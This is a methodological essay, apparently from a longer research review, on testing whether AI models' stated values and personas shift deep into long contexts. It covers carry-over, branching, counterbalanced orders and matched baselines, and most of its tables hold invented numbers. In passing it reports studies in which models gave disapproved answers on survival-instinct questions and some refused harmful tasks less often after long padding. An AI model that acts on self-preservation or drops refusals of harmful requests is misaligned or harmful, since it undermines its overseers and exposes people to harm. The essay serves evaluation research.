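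At 64K tokens, with worked solutions as filler, repeating the problem at the end brought MiMo-v2-Flash and Kimi k2.5 back to within 2 points of their scores with the problem only at the end. Qwen scored 84% with the repeated problem, compared with 94% when the problem was only at the end, and GLM-4.7-FlashX scored 78%, compared with 90%. These gaps are five and six problems out of 50, so they could be due to chance.

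With a value probe, the second diagnostic has a different use. If the researcher repeats the honesty question after the minutes, the model answers the copy, and that answer doesn't show how it would have answered the original alone. But the researcher can compare runs with and without the copy. If the model chooses honesty in 95% of runs with the copy and 75% without it, deferring the answer has made a difference of 20 percentage points, whether the model overlooked the question or the later text swayed it.

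### How much this says about values

Word problems are indirect evidence about values because they take several steps to solve, whereas the clerk's question needs only a one-word answer and no calculation. The surrounding text also matters more than the subject of the test. A single question about honesty in the middle of planning minutes resembles the condition with neutral prose, where most of the models lost little accuracy. A session in which the user has asked forty other things, or a questionnaire of forty items, is closer to the conditions with unanswered questions, so the risk of a worse answer is probably much higher.

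Nobody seems to have repeated the Context Rot Evaluation on GPT, Claude or Gemini models as of October 2026. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) reports a related weakness in Claude Opus 4.5, which was less accurate on mathematics problems in 64K contexts when its reasoning copied more of the surrounding text. This is a correlation, and harder problems may cause both the copying and the lower accuracy. The question's position also did not vary.

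*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing values. Its tests of seven reasoning models included multiple-choice questions on self-awareness and survival instinct, written to detect undesirable tendencies. The question always came last, after irrelevant text that usually exceeded 12,000 tokens. When that text was a random chat history, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 97.9% to 76.3% on self-awareness and from 84.4% to 53.7% on survival instinct. Random documents lowered the scores less, to 85.4% and 79.3%.

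The drop on survival instinct is hard to dismiss as noise because of how the test is scored. According to the paper, a model passes a question if at least one of eight sampled answers is the approved one. Random guessing among four options would pass about 90% of the time. A score of 53.7% therefore means that on many questions the model repeatedly chose a disapproved answer or failed to give a usable one. The score doesn't separate these two cases, and a study of values needs to distinguish them.

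Refusals of harmful requests raise the same problem. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 tokens of padding. As the padding grew, GPT-4.1-nano refused more often and Grok 4 Fast refused less often. Both models also became much worse at harmless tasks, so the changes in refusal may not reflect changes in values. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

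They compared padding before and after the task only on task scores, not refusals, and the scores fell more slowly when the padding came first. The shift in refusals may therefore come from the context's length rather than the request's position. Lee and colleagues found that refusal rates shifted in opposite directions for different models even when the request came at the end. With random documents in front, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate for disguised harmful requests rose from 38% to 49%, and gpt-oss-120b's fell from 82% to 76%.

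### Four ways for a value probe to fail

When a model fails on a value question, its reply may look like any other, because there is no wrong answer to reveal the failure as a wrong number would in a word problem.

The model may finish its summary of the minutes and stop without answering the value question. Lee and colleagues saw something similar when they put a random chat history after the question, because models then tended to answer only the last message. Missing answers are easy to count, but percentages calculated only from the answers received leave them out.

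The model may answer a neighbouring question instead of the value question, and this error is visible only when the two questions call for different kinds of answer. Suppose a question about honesty asks for a number from 1 to 5 and is placed in council minutes where a councillor asks whether the car park should stay open. A reply of "yes" clearly answers the councillor's question. But if the surrounding text contains other value questions that also ask for a number from 1 to 5, a "4" could be the answer to any of them.

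Nearby text can bias a model's answer even when the model reads the question and answers it properly. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) showed this with short prompts. They put brief, unrelated stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral dilemmas. Unpleasant stories lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the moral action by more than 30%, even when the right choice was obvious.

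Much of that drop came from having any story at all, since neutral stories also lowered Llama's score. Even in the most affected model, unpleasant stories lowered scores by only about 10% relative to neutral ones, and GPT-4.1 was often unaffected. This study suggests that ordinary filler has small effects on stronger models, though it did not test long contexts or deferred answers.

A model that retains little of the question may give the answer an AI assistant would usually give, such as a polite preference for honesty. Models also give generic answers to questions they have read properly, so a generic answer doesn't show that the model missed the question. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine tests, including how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. Even when the models could see the exact test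 questions, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.24. When the same models predicted the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28.

The default can also be a single word. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) tested models that process images. One of them, LLaVA-1.5, answered "Yes" to every question on three tests when the question came before the image. Putting the question after the image raised its accuracy on one of these tests from 50% to 87%. If the questions had been about values, answering "Yes" every time would have made LLaVA's values look extremely stable.

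### A factual question in the same place

The first two failures are visible in the replies as long as the formats differ, but the others are not. A researcher can estimate how often the model overlooks the probe by replacing it with a neutral factual question and running the same context again. Unlike the value question, the factual question has a right answer, so the researcher can tell when the model has missed it.

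The check should resemble the probe in everything but subject. For "Which matters more to you, honesty or kindness?", a suitable check is "Which is closer to the Sun, Venus or Saturn?", with the same directions and the same request for a one-word reply. The answer, "Venus", is neither "yes" nor a small number and is unlikely to occur in planning minutes, so a model that has missed the question is unlikely to write it. A model that has missed the value probe could still write "honesty", because the persona instruction contains the word.

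Suppose the researcher runs each question 100 times in arrangement C, with the question at the end of the minutes, and 100 times in arrangement D, with the question halfway through and the answer deferred until the end. These numbers are invented.

| Question and arrangement | Honesty | Kindness | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value probe, C | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Value probe, D | 66 | 22 | 12 |

| Question and arrangement | Venus | Other answer | No answer |
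|---|---|---|---|
| Check, C | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Check, D | 70 | 16 | 14 |

In D, 66 of the 88 replies chose honesty (75%), an apparent shift of 20 points from C. But the check failed in 30 of the 100 runs in D. If the model overlooked the value probe equally often, it did so in the 12 runs with missing answers and in 18 of the 88 runs with replies.

Nobody knows which 18 they are, but the two extreme cases set limits. If all 18 were "kindness", then 66 of the 70 genuine answers were "honesty", which is 94%, nearly the same as in C. If all 18 were "honesty", then 48 of the 70 genuine answers were "honesty", or 69%. The shift could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to 26 points. The actual range is wider, because with 100 runs the check's score of 70% could be off by about 9 points either way.

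Now suppose the check had succeeded in 97 runs in D, and the value probe had produced 73 replies of "honesty", 25 of "kindness" and 2 missing answers. Only one failure would then be hidden, and honesty's share of the genuine answers would be between 74% and 75%, so overlooked questions could not explain the 20-point shift.

This reasoning assumes that the model misses both questions equally often, which may not hold. A question about planets stands out from planning minutes, while one about honesty may blend into a passage on whether an official told the truth. The check would then underestimate how often the model misses the honesty question. The researcher could choose a factual question closer to the minutes, such as how many councillors a quorum requires, but the answer might appear in the text. Asking both questions in one message would show whether the model had read that message in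 each run, but it would also change the probe by making it longer and more conspicuous.

Passing the check doesn't rule out colouring, since a chapter on a dishonest planning officer would hardly change the model's answer about the order of the planets. To test for colouring, the researcher can replace the chapter after the probe with one of equal length about drainage, ask the honesty question again and compare the answers.

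## How one question changes the next: carry-over, branching and counterbalancing

The planet question and the honesty question ran in separate copies of the context. Asking everything in one session would take less computation. A researcher could ask the records clerk about honesty and kindness after 3,000 tokens of minutes, about loyalty and fairness after 6,000, and ask a fifth value question after 15,000. By then the persona instruction is further away, but the context also contains the four earlier value questions and the model's answers. The model may copy the form of those answers, stay consistent with their content, or respond as if it were taking a test. If the fifth answer differs from the model's answer to the same question at the start of a session, the cause could be either the distance or the earlier questions and answers.

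Carry-over is the effect of an earlier probe, or of the answer to it, on a later answer. Pollsters have known about it for decades. In September 1997, Gallup asked half of its respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then asked the same about Al Gore. The other half heard the questions in the opposite order. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives the share who said yes:

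| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore's lead was 18 points when each man was asked about first and 3 points when each was asked about second. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* gives another example, from December 2008. Among people who had just rated George W. Bush's performance as president, 88% said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not.

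The two Gallup questions were presumably only seconds apart, so the shift must be almost entirely carry-over. A language model might show more carry-over than people do, because its earlier answers are still in the context, word for word.

### A questionnaire with the earlier answers in view

In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested this with personality traits. They gave seven models a 120-item Big Five questionnaire, both with each item in its own empty context and with all the items in one conversation that kept the model's earlier answers. The models rated statements about themselves, such as that they worry about things, by choosing one of five options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate".

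They ran each version three times while varying one feature: the randomness of sampling (temperature), the wording or order of the options, the instruction, or the wording of the items. The table shows the share of items that got the same score in all three runs, for six of the 35 combinations of model and feature.

| Model | Feature varied | Separate contexts | One conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
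| GPT-4-Turbo | Order of options | 45.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Wording of options | 11.7% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Instruction | 13.3% | 76.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Wording of items | 28.3% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Instruction | 52.5% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Temperature | 40.0% | 24.2% |

Agreement was higher for 26 of the 35 combinations when the questions were asked in one conversation, and lower for 8. Sandhan and colleagues think the earlier answers work as examples that the model follows. They also tested GPT-3.5-Turbo with only the most recent questions and answers in its context, and the more of these they kept, the closer its scores came to those with the full history.

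Higher agreement doesn't make the questionnaire a better measure, because all the runs in this comparison used the same order of questions and any carry-over could push the answers in the same direction each time. Three runs can give the same answer even if the model would not give it in an empty context. The trait profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo each differed clearly between the two versions. The measures of consistency also gave conflicting results. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, keeping the history raised exact agreement for four of the five features, but lowered a measure of how similar its overall trait scores were across runs for all five.

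A second experiment shows how strongly models can imitate their earlier answers. At first, the models chose the neutral option (c) for only two or three of 120 items. Sandhan and colleagues then falsified the history so that the model appeared to have answered (c) to every earlier item. With this history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose (c) for 30 to 35 items, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely.

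Question order also affected those last two models, whose profiles shifted markedly when all the items for one trait were grouped together. The two GPT models kept stable profiles in every order tested. Imitation would produce this shift, because a run of similar items gives the model a run of similar answers to copy.

Sandhan and colleagues nevertheless recommend keeping the conversation history, because models in real use have one. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo play 32 fictional characters and compared the trait scores with human ratings of those characters. Keeping the earlier answers reduced the average error from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4-Turbo. Random answers had an error of 8.21. The gain is small, and few real conversations consist of a hundred questionnaire items.

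All seven models date from 2022 to 2024. Newer models may imitate less, but carry-over has not disappeared. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had four models, including GPT-5, score business texts on several criteria, either one at a time or together. Many scores differed significantly between the two methods, mostly by small to moderate amounts.

### Branching

The simplest way to prevent carry-over is to keep every probe out of the session. Branching does this in five steps:

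1. Run the session to the insertion point and save the exact context, including the system prompt and any tool output.
2. Make a copy, add the value probe to it and record the answer.
3. Discard the copy. For another sample or another probe, start again from the saved context.
4. Continue the main session from the saved context as if nothing had happened.
5. Repeat at the next insertion point.

The fifth probe then follows the same minutes as before but no earlier probes. The dialogue studies by Li and colleagues and by Luz de Araujo and colleagues used versions of this branching method. Researchers have also branched coding sessions. Branching an agent's session takes extra care because part of its state lies outside the context. If the model edits a file on a branch, the change will also appear in the main session, so the researcher has to copy the files too or switch off the tools.

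The main drawback of branching is the extra computation. Suppose a researcher wants to ask four value probes at each of ten evenly spaced points in a 32,000-token session, and to collect 100 answers to each probe at each point. That makes 4,000 branches, with an average of 17,600 tokens of history. Processing them all from scratch takes about 70 million tokens. If the software can store and reuse its work on the shared text, it processes the 32,000 tokens once and adds about 40 per branch, for a total of roughly 200,000.

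*SCBO* (2026), which uses models to predict how people would answer surveys, argues against asking one question per prompt because the model has to process the shared context again each time. It proposes putting several questions in one prompt, which also lets later predictions draw on earlier answers. This may well help predict a person's opinions, but in a test of position it would bring back the carry-over from one question to the next.

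Generating many answers in one batch saves computation but can introduce errors. Kang found that on a later version of the software, batching distorted the answers, while answers generated one at a time matched the model's calculated probabilities. Kang's original checks had used batches, but repeating them with answers generated one at a time led to the same conclusions.

Branching is less reliable when answers are deferred. In arrangement D, the branch must include the 16,460 tokens that follow the probe. That works if those tokens are meeting minutes that the user pasted in. If the model writes some of them, it does so after reading the probe, so the branch may no longer match the main session.

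### The question still interrupts the task

On the branch, the model has to stop summarising minutes and answer a question about itself. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) measured what such an interruption does inside a model. They studied moods and dispositions (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) rather than values. They tested eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each model, they generated 100 ten-turn conversations on topics such as sourdough baking and a rough performance review, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user.

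They built an activation probe for each state. For wellbeing, they had the model answer neutral questions under two system prompts, one for a happy assistant and one for a sad one, and used the scaled difference between its average activations as the direction. They scored each later token by how far its activation lay along that direction. To check the probes, they shifted the model's activations along each direction and asked a judge model which of two replies better fit the state, for example which sounded happier. The judge chose the intended reply in 63% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the state, compared with 50% by chance.

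At every turn, Martorell and Bianchi used a branch to ask the model to rate its state from 0 to 9. They compared the activation probe's score at three places:

- over the model's last reply, before the rating question;
- at the token where the answer to the rating question begins;
- at the token where the next reply begins in the original conversation, after the user's real message.

The second and third places differ only in the user message just before them. The rating question shifted the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the last reply shifted it by the same amount, even though that question doesn't mention mood.

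The scores lost much of their order as well as being displaced. A constant displacement would not matter much, because it would preserve the order. Scores at the start of two consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the score at the start of the answer to the rating question correlated with the score at the start of the real next reply at only 0.12. After the neutral question, the correlation was 0.15.

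The next table shows how the ratings and the activation probe scores changed from turn 1 to turn 10, averaged over the models. The last two columns give the association between ratings and scores, in standard deviations of rating per standard deviation of score, after removing the change over turns.

| State | Change in rating (points) | Change in score before the question (SD) | Association, score before the question | Association, score after the question |
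|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | +0.70 | −0.63 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Interest | +0.86 | −0.51 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | +0.46 | −0.33 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | +0.30 | +0.64 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Over ten turns, all four ratings rose, while three of the four states measured by activation probes fell. A researcher with only the ratings would conclude that the models grew happier and more interested, but the probes indicated the opposite. Across all combinations of model and state, the probe score before the question explained 1.0% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and the score after it explained 8.4%.

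Asking the model how it had felt while writing its last reply strengthened the association with its state during that reply only slightly, by at most 0.05. Martorell and Bianchi also artificially changed the activations in Llama 3.2 3B. Changing them only before the question hardly moved the rating for three of the four states, and for focus it had 29% of the effect of changing them throughout. Changing them from the question onwards had 68% to 104% of the effect of changing them throughout.

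A late answer is therefore weak evidence about the model's state before the question. If the clerk chooses honesty less often after 30,000 tokens of minutes, its answers have changed with position. Showing that honesty also mattered less to the model while it wrote the summary would need separate evidence, such as how the summary treats an official's embarrassing mistake.

This evidence has limits. Martorell and Bianchi note that the activations at the start of an answer may already represent the number the model is about to give, which would strengthen the association after the question. All their questions used one template that required a single-digit answer, so much of the displacement may come from the format. An open question about values might disturb the model less. The activation probes may also measure the mood expressed in the text rather than an underlying state. Values are also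 presumably more stable than moods. Larger models showed slightly smaller displacements, but their ratings tracked the earlier state no better, at least up to 27 billion parameters.

The neutral question is a useful control in any study that reads activations on a branch. If a question about length changes the activations as much as a question about honesty does, the change comes from the interruption or the answer format rather than the subject.

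### Measuring carry-over with branches

A researcher may want to know how large carry-over is instead of merely avoiding it. Kang's method asks question A and records how likely each answer is. It then makes two copies of the conversation, writes "yes" as the model's answer in one and "no" in the other, and asks question B in both. The probability of a "yes" to B when it follows A is

$$P_{AB}(B) = p_A(\text{yes})\,P(B \mid A = \text{yes}) + p_A(\text{no})\,P(B \mid A = \text{no})$$

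and the carry-over from A is the difference between this and the probability of a "yes" to B when B comes first.

In an invented example, the clerk chooses honesty 80% of the time when the honesty probe comes first. The researcher then adds an earlier question, whether officials should ever hide a mistake to spare a colleague, and the model says no in 90% of runs. It chooses honesty 90% of the time after a "no" but only 40% after a "yes", so the overall rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%. The average carry-over is only 5 points, even though the rate differs by 50 points depending on the earlier answer. When the model answers the earlier question freely, only one run in ten counts toward the 40% figure.

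Kang applied the method to Qwen3-4B, a small model, using 18 pairs of questions, most of them from old opinion surveys. For one pair, asking a question second instead of first raised the probability of a "yes" by 99 percentage points. For another, the order changed neither answer by as much as 1 point. The effects were often extreme because the model was nearly certain of most answers. In 17 of the 18 pairs, more than half of the measured answers had a probability above 99% for one option. When a model is this certain, carry-over either has no visible effect or reverses the answer, whereas in the Clinton–Gore poll it changed the answers of 7 or 8 people in a hundred. The study is a preprint about a single model, so the effects may not be the same size elsewhere.

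### Orders for probes that share a context

Branching isn't always possible. The service that runs the model may not let the researcher copy a session, or the study may concern a questionnaire that the model always answers in one go. In either case, the researcher can use counterbalancing, which means varying the order of the probes across runs so that each probe appears equally often in every position.

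Four probes have 24 possible orders, but a few well-chosen ones can do much of the work. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, dealt with experiments that apply several treatments in turn to the same material, where each treatment may affect the result of the next. Williams showed how to balance the effect of the immediately preceding treatment with $n$ orders when the number of treatments $n$ is even, and with $2n$ orders when it is odd. For four probes, one such square is:

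| Session | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each letter appears once in every row and once in every column, which makes this a Latin square. Neighbours are also balanced, because each of the twelve possible ordered pairs appears exactly once: AB, BD and DC in session 1; BC, CA and AD in session 2; CD, DB and BA in session 3; and DA, AC and CB in session 4.

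If the letters are numbered from 0 to 3, session 1 reads 0, 1, 3, 2. The steps between these numbers are +1, +2 and +3, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 3. Each later session adds 1 to every number in the session before it, so the same three steps start from different letters each time, and no letter can follow the same letter twice.

Many Latin squares lack this second property. In the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, each probe still takes each position once, but B follows A in three sessions and never follows C or D. If probe A raises the next answer by 8 points, B's average over these four sessions rises by 6 points and the averages of C and D don't change. In the Williams square, B, C and D each follow A once, so all three averages rise by 2 points and the differences between them stay the same.

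Probe A is a small exception, because it never follows itself. Its average doesn't rise, so it looks 2 points lower than it should beside the others, and the researcher has to correct for this in the analysis. *Change-over designs* (1970) describes a remedy, which is to repeat the last probe, as in ABDCC. Every probe then follows every probe once, including itself.

That remedy would probably backfire with a language model. Even people tend to repeat their answer when they hear a question again, and *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, 2014) treats this as a basic property of opinion polls, whether or not another question comes in between. A model that can see its first answer to C will probably copy it, so the second answer would reveal little about carry-over from other probes.

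### What the square leaves unbalanced

The square balances only first-order carry-over, the effect of the immediately preceding probe. D comes two places after A in session 1, and B does in session 4, but C never does. If the answer to A still has an effect two questions later, that effect will reach B and D but not C. This is a realistic worry with a language model, since every earlier answer stays in the context.

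Williams's follow-up paper, *Experimental Designs Balanced for Pairs of Residual Effects* (1950), balances the two preceding treatments together, which requires $n(n-1)$ orders for $n$ treatments. Four probes then need 12 sessions instead of 4, and a 40-item questionnaire would need 1,560 instead of 40. The design would still not account for the answer three questions back.

Counterbalancing also leaves the original confound in place. It makes the probes comparable with one another, because each has been in every position, but it doesn't make the positions comparable, because the fourth probe always follows three answers and the first follows none. If answers in fourth place are less in character, the cause could be the distance from the persona instruction or the three earlier answers, and counterbalancing can't separate the two. The researcher can separate them with a few branches, by asking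 the same probe at the same depth on a copy that contains the minutes but has neutral text of equal length in place of the earlier probes and answers. The difference between the two answers estimates the effect of the earlier probes and answers, and the branch answers at different depths show any effect of depth that remains without them.

Averaging over the orders can hide opposite shifts, just as averaging over personas can. The invented results below show the percentage of runs in which the model chose the value that the persona instruction favours.

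| Probe | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| D | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The flat average hides an interaction between probe and position, since A fell by 15 points and B rose by 15. The separate rows show this interaction but don't explain it, because each cell comes from a single order. Probe A in third place always follows B and then C, so its 85% may reflect its position or those two earlier answers. Repeating the same four orders would only make the 85% more precise. Additional orders or branches are needed to separate the two explanations.

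The Clinton–Gore poll has the same problem. Gore leads by 10.5 points when the two orders are averaged, but this average hides how much smaller his lead was among answers to the question asked second.

Kang found a more extreme case involving option labels rather than positions. Each survey question had two options with the neutral labels A and B, and Kang ran every pair of questions with the labels assigned both ways. For one pair from 1997, under the first assignment, the model's two answers were 56 points less likely to disagree in one question order than in the other. With the labels swapped, they were 92 points more likely to disagree in that same order. Pooling the two assignments gives an increase of 18 points, which matches neither result.

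## Baselines matched for position and length

Branching keeps earlier probes out of a session, but the researcher still needs a baseline to compare the branch with. The easiest baseline is a new chat that contains only the question, but it differs from a late branch in length, content and persona instruction, so the comparison can't show which of them changed the answer.

### Six contexts for one question

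The table gives invented results for the honesty question. All four long contexts have 32,000 tokens. In the last one, 300 tokens of neutral text replace the persona instruction.

| Text before the question | Honesty chosen |
|---|---|
| None (empty context) | 70% |
| Persona instruction only (first turn) | 95% |
| Persona instruction, then meaningless filler | 88% |
| Persona instruction, then unrelated real text | 76% |
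| Persona instruction, then the planning minutes | 74% |
| The planning minutes without a persona instruction | 62% |

Compared with the empty context, the late answer of 74% is only 4 points higher, as if almost nothing had happened. Compared with the first turn, it is 21 points lower. The contexts in between divide that drop into three parts:

$$95 - 74 = (95 - 88) + (88 - 76) + (76 - 74)$$

Adding any long text lowers the score by 7 points, using real text instead of meaningless text lowers it by another 12, and using the minutes instead of other real text lowers it by 2 more. Testing a shuffled copy of the minutes would show whether those 2 points depend on the order of the passages. The 7-point drop still combines the effects of context length and distance from the instruction, and separating them requires moving the instruction.

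The last row helps separate the persona instruction's effect from the model's default. The instruction adds 25 points in a short context (95 − 70) and 12 points after the minutes (74 − 62), so its effect roughly halves. The default also falls by 8 points, from 70% to 62%. The 13-point loss in the instruction's effect and the 8-point fall in the default add up to the 21-point drop from 95% to 74%. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used this kind of no-persona baseline in their long dialogues.

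Only the long contexts can serve as matched-position baselines for one another, because they share the same probe, probe depth and context length. Depth and length should be matched in tokens, and the contexts should also have the same number of messages with the same roles. A model may treat meaningless filler as a fault in the input, so unrelated real text is a useful second control.

### Beliefs compared with an empty context

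Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the first kind of baseline in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model a question, gave it a task that filled its context, and asked the question again. They then compared $p(y \mid x, \varnothing)$ with $p(y \mid x, c)$, where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $c$ the accumulated context.

Some tasks were meant to change a model's stated beliefs. Two models debated a moral dilemma or a safety question, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated beliefs after debate, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. In other tasks, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures and then supported or opposed statements on subjects such as gun control. The share of answers that changed after reading ranged from 6.7% for GPT-OSS-120B to 27.2% for Grok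 4.

The debate figures mix several causes. Each model had an instruction to take a side, so its later answer may partly follow that instruction.

Some answers would also change without any added context. If a model gives its favoured answer in 84% of runs, two empty chats will disagree in 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or about 27%, of cases, the same as Grok 4's rate. The models may well be more consistent than that, but the main results include neither a repeat of the question in a second empty chat nor a test with neutral text of equal length.

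The same problem affects their 0–100 agreement scale, on which they counted movement away from the initial stance as positive. If a model answers 40 or 60 at random each time, half of its second answers match the first and half move 20 points away, so the average shift is +10 even though the context had no effect.

The direction of the shifts is better evidence. Geng and colleagues found that reading conservative or progressive texts moved models' stated beliefs towards the politics of the text. Neither length nor random variation would produce these opposite shifts, so the two kinds of reading partly control for each other, even without filler text.

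The excerpts also varied in length, at 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens. Longer excerpts generally produced larger shifts with two conservative books, while shifts with two progressive books usually came early or not at all. But longer excerpts also contained more of the argument, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Another test varied content more directly, using ten survey questions and three conservative texts. The full texts changed 90% of Grok 4's answers. The ten sentences closest in meaning to each question, given alone, changed 76.7%. Replacing the 200 closest sentences with a redaction mark left the rate at 90%. Geng and colleagues conclude that the shift comes from the broader framing of the texts. The result with ten sentences also suggests that a long context was mostly unnecessary to change Grok 4's answers to these questions, although with only 30 answers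 per condition, a single answer moves the rate by more than 3 points. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed too few answers to show a clear pattern.

Jiayi Geng's AIhub summary, *The malleable mind* (2026), describes Grok 4 as "trained on" the conservative texts. The experiment only placed the texts in the model's context and did not change its weights.

### A persona questioned before its first turn

A first-turn baseline keeps the persona instruction and leaves out the conversation. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, used one for simulated clients who discussed a personal problem with another model. Each client answered questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation and again at intervals during it. The measure of drift was

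$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\left(E(A^{(0)}), E(A^{(t)})\right)$$

where $A^{(0)}$ is the first answer, $A^{(t)}$ is the answer at turn $t$, and $E$ turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Identical answers have a drift of 0.

This distance measures the size of a change but not its direction, and the baseline does not separate the effect of length from the effect of content. For example, a client who arrives anxious about debt and receives a sensible plan may reasonably be calmer ten turns later, but the formula counts that change as drift.

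The study's main comparison is better controlled. It used 150 conversations per condition, each with at most 20 messages. The client received its history either in the standard format or with every message labelled as its own or its partner's. The labels reduced drift in answers about emotion by 0.042 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.031 for DeepSeek and 0.032 for Qwen. Both formats had the same first-turn baseline and the same cap on length, so neither the baseline nor the cap is likely to explain the reduction. The conversations still differed, because the models wrote new ones in each format.

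The standard format also led models to take over their partner's role. Human annotators found this in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models, and in none with the new labels. The way the software labels the history can therefore cause part of what looks like a persona fading over a dialogue.

### Coding sessions against filler of equal length

In *CONTEXTECHO* (May 2026), Ding, Yu and colleagues built a benchmark around a matched baseline. They later expanded it from 3 to 57 donated sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. They measured conversational register, meaning whether a model speaks of itself as a cautious assistant or as someone with tastes and experiences. The sessions tested no persona instruction, so "drift" here means a departure from the model's usual way of talking about itself.

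The comparison across models used one Claude Code session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, where a step is one message from the user or the model. Ding and colleagues branched it at 12 positions, from step 100 to step 8,800. At each position they prepared two contexts, one with text from the session and one with pseudo-Latin filler matched to it in character count and turn structure. They added a question to each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers without being told which context they came from. A score of 3 meant a fully assistant-like answer, such as a denial of having preferences, and 0 meant an unhedged personal claim.

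The suite has 25 probes: 4 about identity, 8 about experience, 4 about preferences, 4 about the relationship with the user, and 5 about coding. The main analysis uses the coding questions. The drift gap at step $t$ is

$$\Delta(t) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left(\bar{J}^{\,\text{filler}}_{t,p} - \bar{J}^{\,\text{real}}_{t,p}\right)$$

where $P$ is the set of probes and $\bar{J}$ is the average score for one probe. A positive gap means that the real session made the answers less assistant-like than the filler did. The next table works this out for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at step 8,800, with ten answers to each question in each context.

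| Question about | Filler | Real session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite programming language | 2.80 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Ever having debugged a frustrating problem | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| The most beautiful kind of code | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Getting tired of helping with bugs | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Redesigning a part of itself | 1.90 | 1.50 | 0.40 |
| Average | 2.10 | 0.92 | 1.18 |

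The five differences add up to 5.90, an average of 1.18. The debugging question accounts for half of the total. After a real session, a model that mentions a frustrating bug may just be describing what is in its context, but the scale counts this as drift. Without that question, the average would be about 0.73.

Of the 23 models compared, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30 on the 0–3 scale. The largest gap, 1.00 for Kimi K2.6, comes from a single position. The other 22 models were averaged over all 12 positions, and the table shows seven of them. Small mismatches in the last column come from rounding.

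| Model | Filler | Real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | +0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | +0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

A gap near zero can mean that a model stayed assistant-like in both contexts, as Llama 3.3 70B did, or that it gave personal answers in both, as Claude Opus 4.1 did. Opus 4.1's filler score was only 0.88 and could not fall much, so its small gap doesn't show that it keeps the assistant register. Researchers should publish both scores along with the difference.

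The gap also depended on the question. In six models that shifted, it averaged 0.09 for questions about identity, 0.42 for preferences, 0.61 for coding and 0.63 for the relationship with the user. Five factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, produced no gap in 21 of 22 models. The preference questions are the closest to questions about values, but they cover books, music, beauty and mornings or nights, and none requires a choice between values such as honesty and kindness.

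### An early shift that does not grow

In a closer look at the start of the representative session, Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single message. Sonnet 4.6 had almost no gap through step 5 but reached 0.68 by step 25. Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.24 at step 1 to 0.64 at step 5, and Opus 4.1 never showed a clear positive gap. Each context had 25 answers, so most of these figures could be off by about 0.4 in either direction.

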